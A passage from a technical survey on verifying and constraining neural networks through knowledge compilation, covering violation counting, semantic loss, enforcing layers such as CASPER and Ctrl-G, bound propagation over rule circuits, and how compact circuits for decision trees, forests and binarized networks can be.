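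The running times of Morettin and colleagues show how quickly the cost grows. Their network had only three inputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons. For 100 test inputs, they checked whether the probability of a changed prediction within a distance ε was below 10%. Bound propagation, which identifies neurons that stay active or inactive throughout the region and simplifies the formula accordingly, made this much faster:

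| ε | Average time without bound propagation | With bound propagation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.9 s | 0.35 s |
| 0.05 | 84 s | 10 s |
| 0.1 | 276 s | 71 s |

At ε = 0.2, the 12 inputs that failed the check took an average of 5,067 seconds each, even with bound propagation. Dividing the region into parts and stopping once the answer was certain reduced the average to 2,744 seconds.

### Faster volume estimates

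Approximating the volumes can take less computation than finding them exactly. *Efficient Volume Computation for SMT Formulas* (Shaw, Sarkar and Meel, 2025) presents an approximate method that allows the polytopes to overlap. Earlier tools first divide the solutions into separate polytopes, which can greatly increase the number of polytopes. In one case, seven overlapping polytopes became 20,595 separate ones.

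The tool ttc keeps a random sample of points and processes the polytopes one at a time. For each polytope, it estimates the volume, removes the sample points inside it, and adds new random points from the polytope at the current density. If the sample becomes too large, the tool halves the density and discards each point with probability 1/2. At the end, it divides the number of points by the density.

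Shaw and colleagues give the example of two squares with sides of length 20 that overlap in an area of 100. At a density of 0.1 points per unit of area, the first square contributes about 40 points. The algorithm removes the 10 or so that also lie in the second square, then adds 40 new ones. The resulting 70 points give an estimate of 70/0.1 = 700, which is the area the two squares cover together.

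With a limit of one hour per problem, ttc solved 1,112 of 1,131 synthetic problems, while the best earlier approximate tool solved 145. An exact tool solved 142, and on these ttc's median error was 5.9% and its largest was 39%. In theory, the algorithm guarantees any chosen accuracy with any chosen confidence, but the version that Shaw and colleagues tested does not, because it estimates the volume of polytopes with a faster method that has no guarantee. Known methods with a guarantee take on the order of 10¹⁶ · n³ steps in n dimensions.

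The test problems had up to 34 dimensions, more than the number of inputs to many control networks. But they had at most 42 polytopes, and none came from a neural network. The running time is proportional to the number of polytopes, so a network with 10¹³ regions would take too long unless a few large polytopes can cover the violations. This may be possible if the violation does not depend on most of the neurons, because one polytope can then cover many activation patterns.

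### Counting unsafe inputs without compiling

A verifier that only returns yes or no can also be used for counting. *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, by Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), defines the violation rate as the share of inputs in a given region that violate a safety property. They round the inputs to a fixed number of decimal places so that the region contains finitely many points. Counting the violations exactly is #P-complete.

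The exact method uses a verifier to check whether a region contains a violation and whether it contains a safe input. A region with no violations adds nothing to the count, and a region with no safe inputs adds all of its points. If a region contains both, the method cuts it in half and repeats the two checks on each half. In a small example with two inputs between 0 and 1, rounded to two decimal places, 8,951 of the 10,201 points are violations (87.7%).

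The method works with any verifier that always gives a correct answer, but it must call the verifier many times. For networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons, it took between 196 and 234 minutes. With five inputs, it did not finish in 24 hours.

Marzari and colleagues therefore developed an approximate method, CountingProVe, which follows a single random path through the subdivisions:

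1. Sample some violations in the current region.
2. Cut the region at the median of the samples along one dimension, so that each side has about half of the violations.
3. Choose one side by a fair coin flip and discard the other.
4. Repeat until the exact method can count the remaining violations quickly.
5. Multiply that count by 2 for each cut, then divide by a safety factor 2^β.

Each violation survives a cut with probability 1/2, wherever the cut is made. The count after s cuts, multiplied by 2ˢ, therefore equals the true number of violations on average, even if the samples are poor. By Markov's inequality, this estimate divided by 2^β exceeds the true number with probability at most 2^(−β). The method repeats this t times and keeps the lowest result, which is too high only if all t results are, and this happens with probability at most 2^(−βt).

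With the values used in the experiments, β = 0.02 and t = 350, a single result may well be too high, but the lowest is a correct lower bound with probability at least 1 − 2⁻⁷, or 99.2%. Applying the same method to the safe inputs and subtracting from 100% gives an upper bound. Here are some of the results:

| Network | Inputs | Exact rate | Time | CountingProVe | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model_2_20 | 2 | 20.78% | 234 min | 19.7–22.6% | 42 min |
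| Model_5_50 | 5 | – | over 24 h | 48.59–52.22% | 124 min |
| Model_10_76 | 10 | – | over 24 h | 74.25–77.23% | 300 min |
| ACAS Xu 2.1 | 5 | – | over 24 h | 0.45–5.01% | 246 min |
| ACAS Xu 2.7 | 5 | – | over 24 h | 2.35–5.22% | 240 min |

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for aircraft and a standard test for verifiers. It consists of 45 networks, each with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. The property in the table restricts when "clear of conflict" may receive the highest score for an intruding aircraft that is far away and much slower than one's own. A verifier finds violations in 34 of the 45 networks. Marzari and colleagues argue that violation rates would help to choose the safest of several such networks. However, the intervals for the five ACAS Xu networks in their main results all contain 3%, so they do not show which of the five is safest.

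Random sampling would also have been much faster in these tests. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 12,000 runs are enough to estimate a rate to within 1.5 percentage points with 99% confidence. That is about as precise as CountingProVe's intervals, and 12,000 runs of a network this size can take less than a second. CountingProVe could be more useful when rates are too low to estimate by sampling, because a verifier can find very rare violations, but the published results include no such case.

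Another approach is to approximate the violating region with simple shapes. If the shapes lie entirely inside the region, their total probability is a guaranteed lower bound on the violation rate. One can add shapes until the bound is tight enough to decide whether the rate is acceptable. Morettin and colleagues trace the idea to FairSquare, a 2017 tool that checks the fairness of small models using boxes as the shapes. A more recent method for ReLU networks, preimage approximation, works similarly. Morettin and colleagues consider its results very promising, although the method assumes that all inputs are equally likely.

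### Numbers with a fixed number of bits

Computers store every number with finitely many bits, so one can also avoid real arithmetic by compiling the bits. A digit image with 784 pixels of 8 bits each becomes 6,272 Boolean variables. No implicit arithmetic constraints link these variables, so theory lemmas are unnecessary, and a count of solutions is again a count of inputs.

For a single neuron with weights of +1 and −1 that outputs one bit, the size of the diagram depends strongly on the variable order. If the diagram tests one pixel after another, the partial sum can have up to 784 × 255 + 1 = 199,921 values, so the diagram has at most about 1.25 billion nodes. Testing the highest bit of every pixel first, then the second-highest bit of every pixel, and so on, lowers this bound to 7.4 million nodes. While the diagram tests bits worth 2ʲ, the partial sums differ by multiples of 2ʲ, and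 all the lower bits together can change the sum by less than 784 × 2ʲ, so at most 1,568 partial sums can still lead to either output.

The bound still grows exponentially with the number of neurons in the first layer. For m neurons, it is about 6,272 × 1,570^m nodes. With two neurons, that is about 15 billion, compared with 480 million for black-and-white pixels. If the neurons also output 8-bit numbers, the diagram has to distinguish up to 256 outputs per neuron instead of two.

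Neighbourhoods also need a different definition. The brightness levels 127 and 128 look almost the same, but their binary forms 01111111 and 10000000 differ in all eight bits, so a Hamming ball over the bits describes similar images poorly. A more natural neighbourhood lets every pixel change by at most one level, and it contains up to 3⁷⁸⁴, or about 10³⁷⁴, images. Testing the highest bits of all pixels first can be the best order for checking all inputs, but it is a bad order for this neighbourhood. Before the last round, the diagram would have to distinguish 2⁷⁸⁴ cases, because each pixel's first seven bits can take two possible values. Testing one pixel after another works well, because a neuron's partial sum has at most 2i + 1 possible values after i pixels.

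General compilers had difficulty even with binary inputs. *Taming Discrete Integration via the Boon of Dimensionality* (2020) examined the 1,056 formulas from NPAQ's tests, which have on the order of 100,000 variables, most of them auxiliary. These formulas were too hard for exact tools such as c2d and D4, which do not efficiently support counting with hidden variables. Encoding 8-bit inputs and activations as clauses would require many more auxiliary variables for the additions alone.

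## Can the rules on a model's outputs be compiled instead of the model?

A safety rule often involves only a few of a model's outputs, even if the model has billions of weights. If only the rule is compiled, the circuit's size depends on the rule, not the model. The model runs as usual, and its outputs supply the values at the circuit's leaves.

Suppose a driving system has three outputs: a for "accelerate", b for "brake" and s for "stop sign seen". The rule is that the car must never accelerate and brake at once (¬a ∨ ¬b), and that it must brake if there is a stop sign (¬s ∨ b). Clauses of this kind are outside the guarantee for constraint languages, but this small system compiles easily. Once b has a value, a and s no longer affect each other, so the circuit is

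(b ∧ ¬a) ∨ (¬b ∧ ¬s).

This is a d-DNNF. Each side of the or-gate leaves one variable free, so it accepts two settings. The rule therefore allows 4 of the 8 possible outputs.

For a particular camera image, say the network gives "accelerate" a probability of 0.1, "brake" 0.8 and "stop sign" 0.9. If the three are independent, one upward pass gives the probability that the rule holds:

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.740.

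The remaining 0.26 consists of 0.18 for not braking at a stop sign and 0.08 for pressing both pedals.

### Encouraging a rule during training

Training a network can include the pass through the circuit. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, defined the semantic loss as the negative logarithm of the probability that the outputs satisfy a rule. For the driving example it is −ln 0.74, or about 0.30, and it falls to 0 when the rule is certain to hold. Training minimizes the ordinary loss plus a multiple of the semantic loss. Computing the semantic loss and its gradient on a compiled circuit takes time linear in the circuit's size.

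The rule's probability, 0.740, changes at a rate of −0.8 with a, +0.8 with b and −0.2 with s. The semantic loss therefore pushes the network to accelerate less and brake more, but also to report fewer stop signs. If s fell to 0 and the other outputs stayed the same, the rule would hold with probability 0.92. Training images with labelled stop signs counteract the push to report fewer of them.

Xu and colleagues tested the loss on networks that predict the shortest path through a 4 × 4 grid with some edges missing. Adding the loss raised the share of predictions that were connected paths between the right points from 7% to 70%. The loss therefore encourages predictions that follow the rule but does not guarantee them.

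### Enforcing a rule on every output

*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026), a paper on systems that combine neural networks with logical rules, distinguishes between encouraging compliance and enforcing it. A training penalty encourages compliance but allows trade-offs, whereas a separate layer can enforce the rules by checking, repairing or rejecting each output while the system runs.

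Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, built such a layer from compiled circuits. For an input x and a possible output y, it computes

p(y | x) = q(y | x) · c(x, y) / Z(x).

Here q is the network's own probability for y, c is 1 if y satisfies the rule and 0 if not, and Z is the total probability of all allowed outputs. In the driving example, Z is 0.740:

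| Output | Network's probability | After the layer |
|---|---|---|
| brake, stop sign | 0.648 | 0.876 |
| brake, no stop sign | 0.072 | 0.097 |
| neither pedal, no stop sign | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| accelerate, no stop sign | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| the four forbidden outputs | 0.260 | 0 |

The rule now holds for every output, whatever the input and however badly the network was trained. Ahmed and colleagues compared the layer with the semantic loss on three tasks: paths in a 4 × 4 grid, rankings of sushi by preference, and cheapest paths across 12 × 12 maps from the game Warcraft II. The table gives the share of valid outputs, with the share of exactly correct ones in brackets:

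| | Grid paths | Sushi rankings | Warcraft paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 7.0% (5.6%) | 2.7% (1.0%) | 56.9% (55.0%) |
| With semantic loss | 75.2% (28.5%) | 69.8% (15.0%) | 61.2% (59.4%) |
| With the layer | 100% (37.6%) | 100% (20.8%) | 100% (78.2%) |

The layer also improved accuracy, but most of its valid grid paths and sushi rankings were still wrong.

Guaranteeing a rule can have unwanted effects if the rule covers both what the system sees and what it does. Suppose the network is 90% sure of a stop sign but gives braking a probability of only 0.05. The allowed outputs then have a total probability of 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14. After the layer divides by this total, the probability of a stop sign drops from 0.9 to 0.29, and the most likely output is to press neither pedal and report no sign. The layer has satisfied the rule by changing the observation. Treating s as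 an input to the rule, which the definition of c allows, prevents this. With s fixed at 1, the only allowed output is to brake.

The computation the layer needs depends on the size of the rule's circuit, which was about 10¹⁰ for the 12 × 12 maps. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) avoids building a circuit for the whole rule. It chooses the outputs one at a time, in an order the user sets. An offline step first eliminates the variables from last to first and adds clauses that rule out dead ends. At run time, each output gets its most probable value among those still possible.

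The order in which the method sets the variables determines which outputs it changes. With the probabilities 0.1, 0.05 and 0.9 and the order s, b, a, it first sets s to 1 (there is a stop sign), so it must then set b to 1 and a to 0, and the car brakes. With the order a, b, s, it first sets a and b to 0 (neither pedal is pressed), so it must then set s to 0 (there is no stop sign).

For r clauses over n variables with at most k values each, the offline step takes time O((r + n) · k^(w+1)). The width w is the largest number of earlier variables that any variable can depend on after elimination. With the best elimination order, w equals the treewidth of the graph that connects variables that appear in the same clause.

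Konathala and colleagues tested CASPER on Warcraft maps of 12 × 12 and 30 × 30 squares. All its paths were valid on both sizes, while the network alone produced 62.5% valid paths on the smaller maps and 6.4% on the larger ones. The semantic probabilistic layer exceeded the limit of five seconds per training example even on the smaller maps, although they encoded the path rule differently from Ahmed and colleagues. On the larger maps, only 12.1% of CASPER's valid paths were also the cheapest.

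Adding CASPER to a finished network without retraining worked almost as well: all the paths were valid, and 11.5% had the minimum total weight. When Konathala and colleagues trained with CASPER and then removed it, only 9.4% of the paths on the larger maps were valid. The network had learned little of the rule, so the guarantee comes almost entirely from enforcing it at run time.

### Rules for generated text

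A language model produces text one token at a time, so a rule about the whole text has to influence each choice before the rest is written. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) describes Ctrl-G, a method for applying rules expressed as finite automata. An automaton reads tokens from left to right and moves between a fixed set of states. For the rule "the text must contain the phrase *gets cold*", three states are enough: nothing found yet, "gets" just read, and phrase found. The text satisfies the rule if the automaton ends in the third state.

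For texts of up to n tokens, such an automaton is an ordered decision diagram with one variable per token. The probability that the rule will hold is then a weighted count over all possible continuations. This count is infeasible for the language model itself, so Ctrl-G uses a hidden Markov model (HMM) trained to imitate it. An HMM moves randomly between hidden states, each with its own probabilities for the next token. Ctrl-G chooses each token with probability proportional to

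(language model's probability of the token) × (HMM's probability that the rule will hold after it).

Suppose the language model assigns two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the HMM estimates the chance of meeting the rule as 0.1 after the first and 0.5 after the second. The products are 0.06 and 0.20, and normalizing them raises the second token's probability from 40% to 77%. Sampling n tokens takes O(nmh²) time for an automaton with m edges and an HMM with h hidden states.

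The output always follows the rule because any token that would make the rule impossible to satisfy gets a weight of 0. An inaccurate HMM can make the text worse but does not break this guarantee. Simpler tools only remove the impossible tokens and leave the other probabilities unchanged. One such tool, asked for a sentence ending in "in the park", attached the phrase to an unrelated string of words, whereas Ctrl-G produced a sentence about a man and a woman walking there.

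In the 2024 tests, Ctrl-G controlled a language model with 7 billion parameters as it continued stories or inserted text into them, using given phrases or a given number of words. All of Ctrl-G's texts met these rules, while GPT-4 met them in 57% of continuations and 36% of insertions. Human raters scored GPT-4 higher on continuations (4.40 against 4.08 out of 5) and Ctrl-G higher on insertions (3.67 against 3.44). GPT-4's results don't show how current models would perform, but Ctrl-G's 100% follows from the method and would hold for any model.

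Later work improves the predictions, changes when the automaton is used, or extends the kinds of rule:

- *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) replaces the plain HMM with one that takes more of the context into account. Rules about keywords remain guaranteed, and the text is more fluent.
- *Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026) uses Ctrl-G during reinforcement learning, so that the model tries out reasoning steps with a chosen structure. The rule holds for these training samples, but training on them only encourages the same structure later.
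- Scribner, Vergari and Belle (2026), in *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models*, guarantee rules about nested structure, such as matching brackets in program code.

Nested structure is difficult for a finite automaton because it needs a different state for each possible sequence of open brackets. With two kinds of bracket and 20 of them open, that takes 2²⁰, or about a million, states. PASTA-G, a method by Scribner and colleagues, uses an automaton with a stack. It computes the probability of closing each open bracket separately and combines the results in polynomial time.

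In Scribner and colleagues' experiment, Ctrl-G's running time grew exponentially with the length of the text, while PASTA-G's grew quadratically. But the experiment used only one kind of bracket, which a finite automaton can handle by counting the open brackets, so the exponential growth probably came from how they built the automaton for Ctrl-G. With two kinds of bracket, exponential growth would be unavoidable. They checked PASTA-G's probabilities on HMMs with two hidden states and texts of up to ten tokens. They have not yet solved the problem that a language model's tokens often do not line up with the grammar's symbols.

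### From one input to a region of inputs

An enforcing layer makes the rule hold for every input, but it does not show how often the network would break the rule without it. For a network without such a layer, the compiled rule only evaluates the outputs for one input at a time. The figure of 0.740 is for a single camera image, and it measures the network's own uncertainty, not the share of images on which the car misbehaves. Proving that the network follows the rule on every input requires combining the rule's violation with the network itself, which may have no small circuit.

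*A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) compiles only the rule and uses a neural-network verifier to bound the outputs over a small region of inputs. The compiled rule is a series of additions, subtractions and multiplications attached to the end of the network, and the verifier passes its bounds through both.

Suppose that over all small changes to the camera image, the probability of accelerating stays between 0.05 and 0.15, the probability of braking stays between 0.75 and 0.85, and the probability of a stop sign is fixed at 0.9. The bounds pass through the circuit gate by gate:

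| Part of the circuit | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| b ∧ ¬a | 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375 | 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.8075 |
| ¬b ∧ ¬s | 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.015 | 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 |
| whole rule | 0.6525 | 0.8325 |

These bounds are correct but slightly too wide. The lower bound uses a braking probability of 0.75 in the first row and 0.85 in the second, and no single image can have both. Rewriting the probability as b(0.9 − a) + 0.1, where each variable appears only once, gives the exact range for these intervals, 0.6625 to 0.8225.

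Such a rewriting does not exist for every rule. In general, the smallest and largest values occur where every output is at one end of its interval, so an exact method may have to try all 2ⁿ combinations for n outputs. Manginas and colleagues show that finding the exact bounds from the formula is NP^#P-hard, meaning as hard as an NP problem in which every step may include a count. Compiling the rule once handles the counting, but the remaining search is still NP-hard.

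One experiment compared the gate-by-gate method with exact bounds through the circuit, on a network that reads several handwritten digits and adds them up. With five digits and changes of up to 0.001 per pixel, the gate-by-gate method verified 76.7% of the test cases and the exact method 78.3%. With changes of up to 0.01, the exact method did not finish a single five-digit case in 72 hours. The gate-by-gate method's loss of precision was therefore small compared with its gain in speed.

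A second experiment used dashcam images and two networks, one to detect red lights and cars in front and one to choose between accelerating and braking. The rule was to brake for a red light or a car in front, and to do exactly one of the two actions. Verification took about 0.09 seconds per image:

| Largest change per pixel | Images verified |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.8% |
| 0.00005 | 92.7% |
| 0.0001 | 82.6% |
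| 0.0005 | 6.2% |
| 0.001 | 0% |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, one brightness level of an ordinary image is about 0.004. The method therefore verified nothing for changes of a quarter of a level. The rule's circuit is tiny in this case, so almost all of the imprecision comes from the bounds on the networks. The method can also fail to verify an image when the rule holds for every allowed change to it.

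Manginas and colleagues count an image as verified if the probability of the rule stays above 0.5, but the car can still break the rule. With probabilities of 0 for accelerating, 0.49 for braking and 0.51 for a stop sign, the first rule holds with probability 0.49 + 0.51 × 0.49 ≈ 0.740, the same as before. But a car that acts on whatever is more likely than not will detect the stop sign and fail to brake.

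For such a car, it is better to check the decisions directly. Any output whose interval lies entirely above or below 0.5 has a fixed value throughout the region. We substitute these values into a DNNF for the violation and check whether a solution remains. In the example with intervals, all three outputs are fixed at a = 0, b = 1 and s = 1, which leaves no solution, so the car obeys the rule on every image in the region.

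### When the outputs depend on each other

The simple pass through the circuit gives correct probabilities only for independent outputs. Manginas and colleagues give an example for the dashcam rule with probabilities of 0.3 for accelerating, 0.7 for braking, 0.6 for a red light and 0.8 for a car in front. Their circuit treats accelerating and braking as two values of a single choice, and the rule holds with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.724, which is above the threshold of 0.5. If the two were independent, the probability would be 0.497, just below the threshold.

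Independence also affects what a network can learn. If a truck hides the roadside and a stop sign is as likely to be there as not, a sensible joint prediction gives probability 0.5 each to "stop sign, brake" and "no stop sign, no brake", which satisfies the rule with certainty. A network with independent outputs cannot express this prediction. If it gives 0.5 to both braking and the stop sign, and 0 to accelerating, the rule holds with probability 0.75. The rule is certain to hold only if the network is certain that it will brake or certain that there is no sign.

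van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, proved that losses of this kind push networks with independent outputs towards overconfidence. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025) likewise gives self-driving cars with a partly blocked view as a case in which the assumption fails.

Marra and colleagues point out that treating outputs as independent is a modelling choice, not a requirement of the field. Ahmed and colleagues, for example, represent the joint distribution of the outputs as a second circuit and multiply it by the rule's circuit. Like conjoining, multiplying is fast if both circuits follow the same vtree, but an arbitrary d-DNNF for the rule may not match the structure of the distribution's circuit. Ctrl-G avoids this mismatch because its automaton and its HMM both process the text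 from left to right.

A weighted average of several independent distributions works with any smooth d-DNNF, because one can run the pass once for each distribution and take the same weighted average of the results. Two distributions are enough for the hidden stop sign. In one, there is a sign and the car brakes, and in the other, there is no sign and the car does not brake.

### Rules that are too large to compile

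Some rules on outputs are as hard to compile as a network. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) gives the example of Sudoku, whose rules are 810 statements that two cells must have different digits. No existing exact compiler can produce a manageable circuit for the full 9 × 9 board. Even one statement that x and y differ is outside the guarantee for constraint languages when there are more than two values, because its selection matrix is empty only on the diagonal.

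Many methods avoid the large circuit by treating the parts of a rule as independent. In the driving example, the car avoids pressing both pedals with probability 0.92 and avoids ignoring a stop sign with probability 0.82. Multiplying these gives a 0.754 probability of satisfying both parts, close to the correct 0.740, but the error can be arbitrarily large for other rules. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* proposes compressing the circuits as they are multiplied, which keeps more of the dependence between the parts. Its estimates were orders of magnitude more accurate than those of earlier methods. An estimate can help train a network or measure compliance, but it does not guarantee that the network follows the rule.

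Rules about every object in a scene or a network grow with the number of objects. *On Knowledge Compilation For Two-Variable First-Order Logic* (Meng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) studies rules of this type that use only two variables, x and y. It proves that for one very simple rule, every DNNF circuit has size 2^Ω(n), where n is the number of objects. The rule is that for every x there is a y with P(x, y), and for every x there is a y with P(y, x). If P means "monitors", the rule requires every machine in a group to monitor at least one machine and to have at least one monitor.

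The proof uses the fact that one can convert a DNNF in polynomial time into one that accepts only the solutions with the fewest variables set to 1. For this rule, those solutions are the arrangements in which every machine monitors exactly one machine and has exactly one monitor. They correspond to the n × n permutation matrices, which are known to require DNNFs of exponential size.

The solutions are nevertheless easy to count. Their number is

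Σₖ (−1)ᵏ · C(n, k) · (2ⁿ⁻ᵏ − 1)ⁿ, with k from 0 to n,

which gives 7 of 16 arrangements for two machines and 265 of 512 for three. Like parity constraints, the rule allows fast counting without a small circuit. Meng and colleagues explain that fast counting for two-variable rules relies on the objects being interchangeable. It generally fails once one fixes which machines monitor which, whereas a compiled circuit can still answer such queries. They also built a compiler that exploits the symmetry between objects. It often produced smaller circuits than compiling the written-out rule directly, but it cannot get around the exponential lower bound.

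### Where the variables come from

A circuit needs variables with definite values, but many safety rules are about things that have no exact definition. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) notes that automata work well for rules about words and phrases but do not easily extend to style, safety or persona, which depend on the meaning of the whole text. A rule against certain words compiles easily, but a harmful text can avoid all of them. TRACE therefore uses a hidden Markov model to estimate how likely the finished text is to have an unwanted property such as toxicity, and favours tokens that lower this probability, which makes the property less likely but does not rule it out.

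A classifier can also decide whether a text is harmful and output its answer as a variable h. The rule "if h, then refuse" needs only a tiny circuit, and a layer can enforce it every time. But the compiled rule cannot correct h, so if the classifier misses 2% of harmful requests, the system can answer all of those without breaking the rule.

A network that learns its own variables from a rule may also give them the wrong meaning. Marra and colleagues describe a driving system that must stop for red lights and pedestrians. Because both require the same action, the network can label pedestrians as red lights and still follow the rule. The mistake becomes dangerous if the same network is used in an emergency vehicle that is allowed to cross red lights. To prevent it, developers can train the network on labelled examples of each concept or let people correct its labels, but both take human effort,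 and neither rules out mistakes on new images. In the dashcam experiment, the detection network was trained on labelled examples and reached 97.2% accuracy. When such a network misses a red light and there is no car in front, accelerating satisfies the rule.

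## Can a model be trained or simplified so that it compiles small?

A developer who controls training can choose a model that compiles into a smaller circuit. The type of model, the precision of its weights and the wiring between neurons all affect the circuit's size, but changing them may reduce accuracy. Another option is to keep the model unchanged and accept a circuit that is wrong on some inputs.

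### Models that are circuits already

A decision tree needs no compilation because it is already a free decision diagram, one whose branches never merge. Each inner node tests one variable, no path tests a variable twice, and each leaf gives the answer 0 or 1. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers*, use the example of recognizing hollyhocks from four yes-or-no features. One tree for this task rejects any plant without deciduous foliage. It accepts a remaining plant if its leaves are heart-shaped, and otherwise only if it has both large flowers and a light green stem. The path for heart-shaped leaves doesn't test the last two features, so it covers four inputs, while the longer accepting path tests all four features and covers one. No input follows both paths, so the tree accepts 5 of the 16 possible inputs.

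Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared free decision diagrams with single threshold neurons and with multilayer ReLU networks, all on binary inputs:

| Question | Free decision diagram | Single neuron | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model accept any input? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
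| How many inputs does it accept? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |
| Can k flips change this decision? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Do these input values settle the decision? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Do some k input values settle it? | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

(Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems that would be in NP if every step could call an NP solver.) The first row is not among their results but follows easily, because a neuron reaches its largest sum when exactly the inputs with positive weights are 1, and a multilayer network can simulate any Boolean formula.

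A single neuron is easy to analyze in most ways because its inputs contribute separately. For example, one can find the fewest flips that change a decision by flipping the most influential inputs first. Counting the input combinations that lead to a given decision is harder because it amounts to counting the sets of items that fit into a knapsack. Barceló and colleagues show that this count takes polynomial time if the weights are small integers, and that a polynomial-time approximation exists for any weights. Under standard complexity assumptions, neither result extends to multilayer networks.

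The last row shows that some queries can remain hard even after a model is compiled. Finding the smallest set of input values that settles a decision is NP-complete even for a decision tree. Audemard and colleagues studied nine other queries, including counting, and found that all nine are tractable for decision trees but NP-hard for random forests, boosted trees and binary neural networks.

### Why a vote of trees is hard

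*On Translations between ML Models for XAI Purposes* (de Colnet and Marquis, 2023) points out that single trees are typically not very accurate. A random forest combines many trees and accepts an input if more than half of them do. Each tree is easy to query, but the trees share variables, so their counts cannot simply be multiplied or added.

A majority-vote forest of 2k − 1 trees can express any conjunction of k clauses. Each clause gets a small tree that accepts exactly when the clause holds, and the other k − 1 trees always reject. A majority is k votes, so the forest accepts only if every clause holds. For example, the vertex covers of the 4-cycle are described by four clauses, one per edge, so this construction uses seven trees. If the clauses come from the edges of an expander graph instead, each tree still has at most two tests, but every DNNF for the forest has exponential size.

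A forest may have a small circuit even when no small decision tree computes the same function. For example, if 101 trees each test a different variable and accept when it is 1, their vote is the majority function. A decision tree for this function needs about 4 × 10²⁹ leaves, but its OBDD has 51 × 51 = 2,601 test nodes, because paths that reach the same variable with the same number of ones can merge.

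Forests with very few trees also stay small when compiled. If a forest has m trees with L leaves each, attaching a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, then a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on, gives a single tree with at most Lᵐ leaves. Three trees with eight leaves each give at most 512 leaves, but ten can give about a billion.

*On Tractable XAI Queries based on Compiled Representations* (Audemard, Koriche and Marquis, 2020) describes how to encode a larger forest for an ordinary compiler. The encoding has a variable for each tree and class, defined by the tree's paths, and a threshold constraint for each class. In the paper's toy example, three trees classify fruit as grape, banana or apple, depending on whether it is sweet, green and round. A fruit with none of these properties is labeled both grape and banana, and a fruit with all three gets no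 label. Once a forest is compiled to d-DNNF, counting the inputs that get several labels or none takes polynomial time. Whether the d-DNNF is small enough to build depends on the forest.

### Fewer digits in the weights

For a single neuron, rounding the weights is an effective way to shrink the diagram. Shi and colleagues trained neurons with 256 inputs to tell images of 0 from images of 1 and varied the number of digits kept in each weight. Averaged over ten random seeds, accuracy was about 97.8% with one digit and 98.6% with two. The diagrams grew exponentially with the number of digits, and with five digits all ten runs ran out of memory. The pattern was similar for the other pairs of numerals.

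The growth follows from the O(nW) bound, since keeping one more digit can multiply every integer weight by ten. If the weights average 1 in absolute value, nW is about 655,000 with one decimal place and 6.6 billion with five. Adding the second digit raised accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, which may well justify a diagram ten times as large.

This saving applies to each neuron, not to the step that joins them. Barceló and colleagues proved that counting remains #P-complete for multilayer networks even if all weights are small integers. De Colnet and Marquis showed that a polynomial-time method can convert any network of threshold neurons into an equivalent one whose weights are all +1 or −1. A connection with a small integer weight, such as 5, becomes five copies of the sending neuron, each connected with weight 1. Large weights need a more complicated construction, which can make the network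 much deeper and may be impractical.

One-bit weights cannot make networks easy to compile in general, because a fast compiler for one-bit networks would also work for networks with arbitrary weights. They help only if the developer also keeps the number of neurons small and accepts the smaller network's accuracy.

### Networks designed for a satisfiability solver

If all weights are +1 or −1, every neuron in a fully connected layer depends on every input. *In Search for a SAT-friendly Binarized Neural Network Architecture* (Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reduces these dependencies by also allowing weights of 0. During training, any weight whose underlying real value is close to zero becomes 0, and the others keep only their sign.

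Setting weights to 0 can make a neuron's encoding much smaller. If nine tenths of the weights are 0, a majority neuron with 784 inputs keeps 78 of them, and its diagram shrinks from 154,056 nodes to 39 × 40 = 1,560. The number of clauses given to a solver falls by a similar factor, because the encoding that Narodytska and colleagues use needs extra variables in proportion to the number of inputs times the threshold.

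Dense neurons also slow a solver down because it can infer little from a partial assignment. Suppose a neuron fires if at least two of ¬a, ¬b and c are true, and the solver has set a to 1. If the neuron were already required to fire, the solver could infer b = 0 and c = 1. But the neuron's output is usually still undetermined at this point, so the solver can't infer b or c and has to keep trying values.

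Narodytska and colleagues report speed-ups of more than 10 to 20 times on their benchmarks without a loss of accuracy. They report these gains for satisfiability queries and approximate counting, and discuss compilation only as another way to analyze such networks. Having few connections does not guarantee that a network compiles small, because the expander networks are also very sparse and have no small DNNF.

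Logic-gate networks go further and replace each neuron with a two-input gate. The wiring is random and stays fixed. During training, each gate is a weighted mixture of the 16 possible two-input functions, and afterwards it becomes one of them. The last layer has a block of output bits for each class, and the network predicts the class whose block has the most ones.

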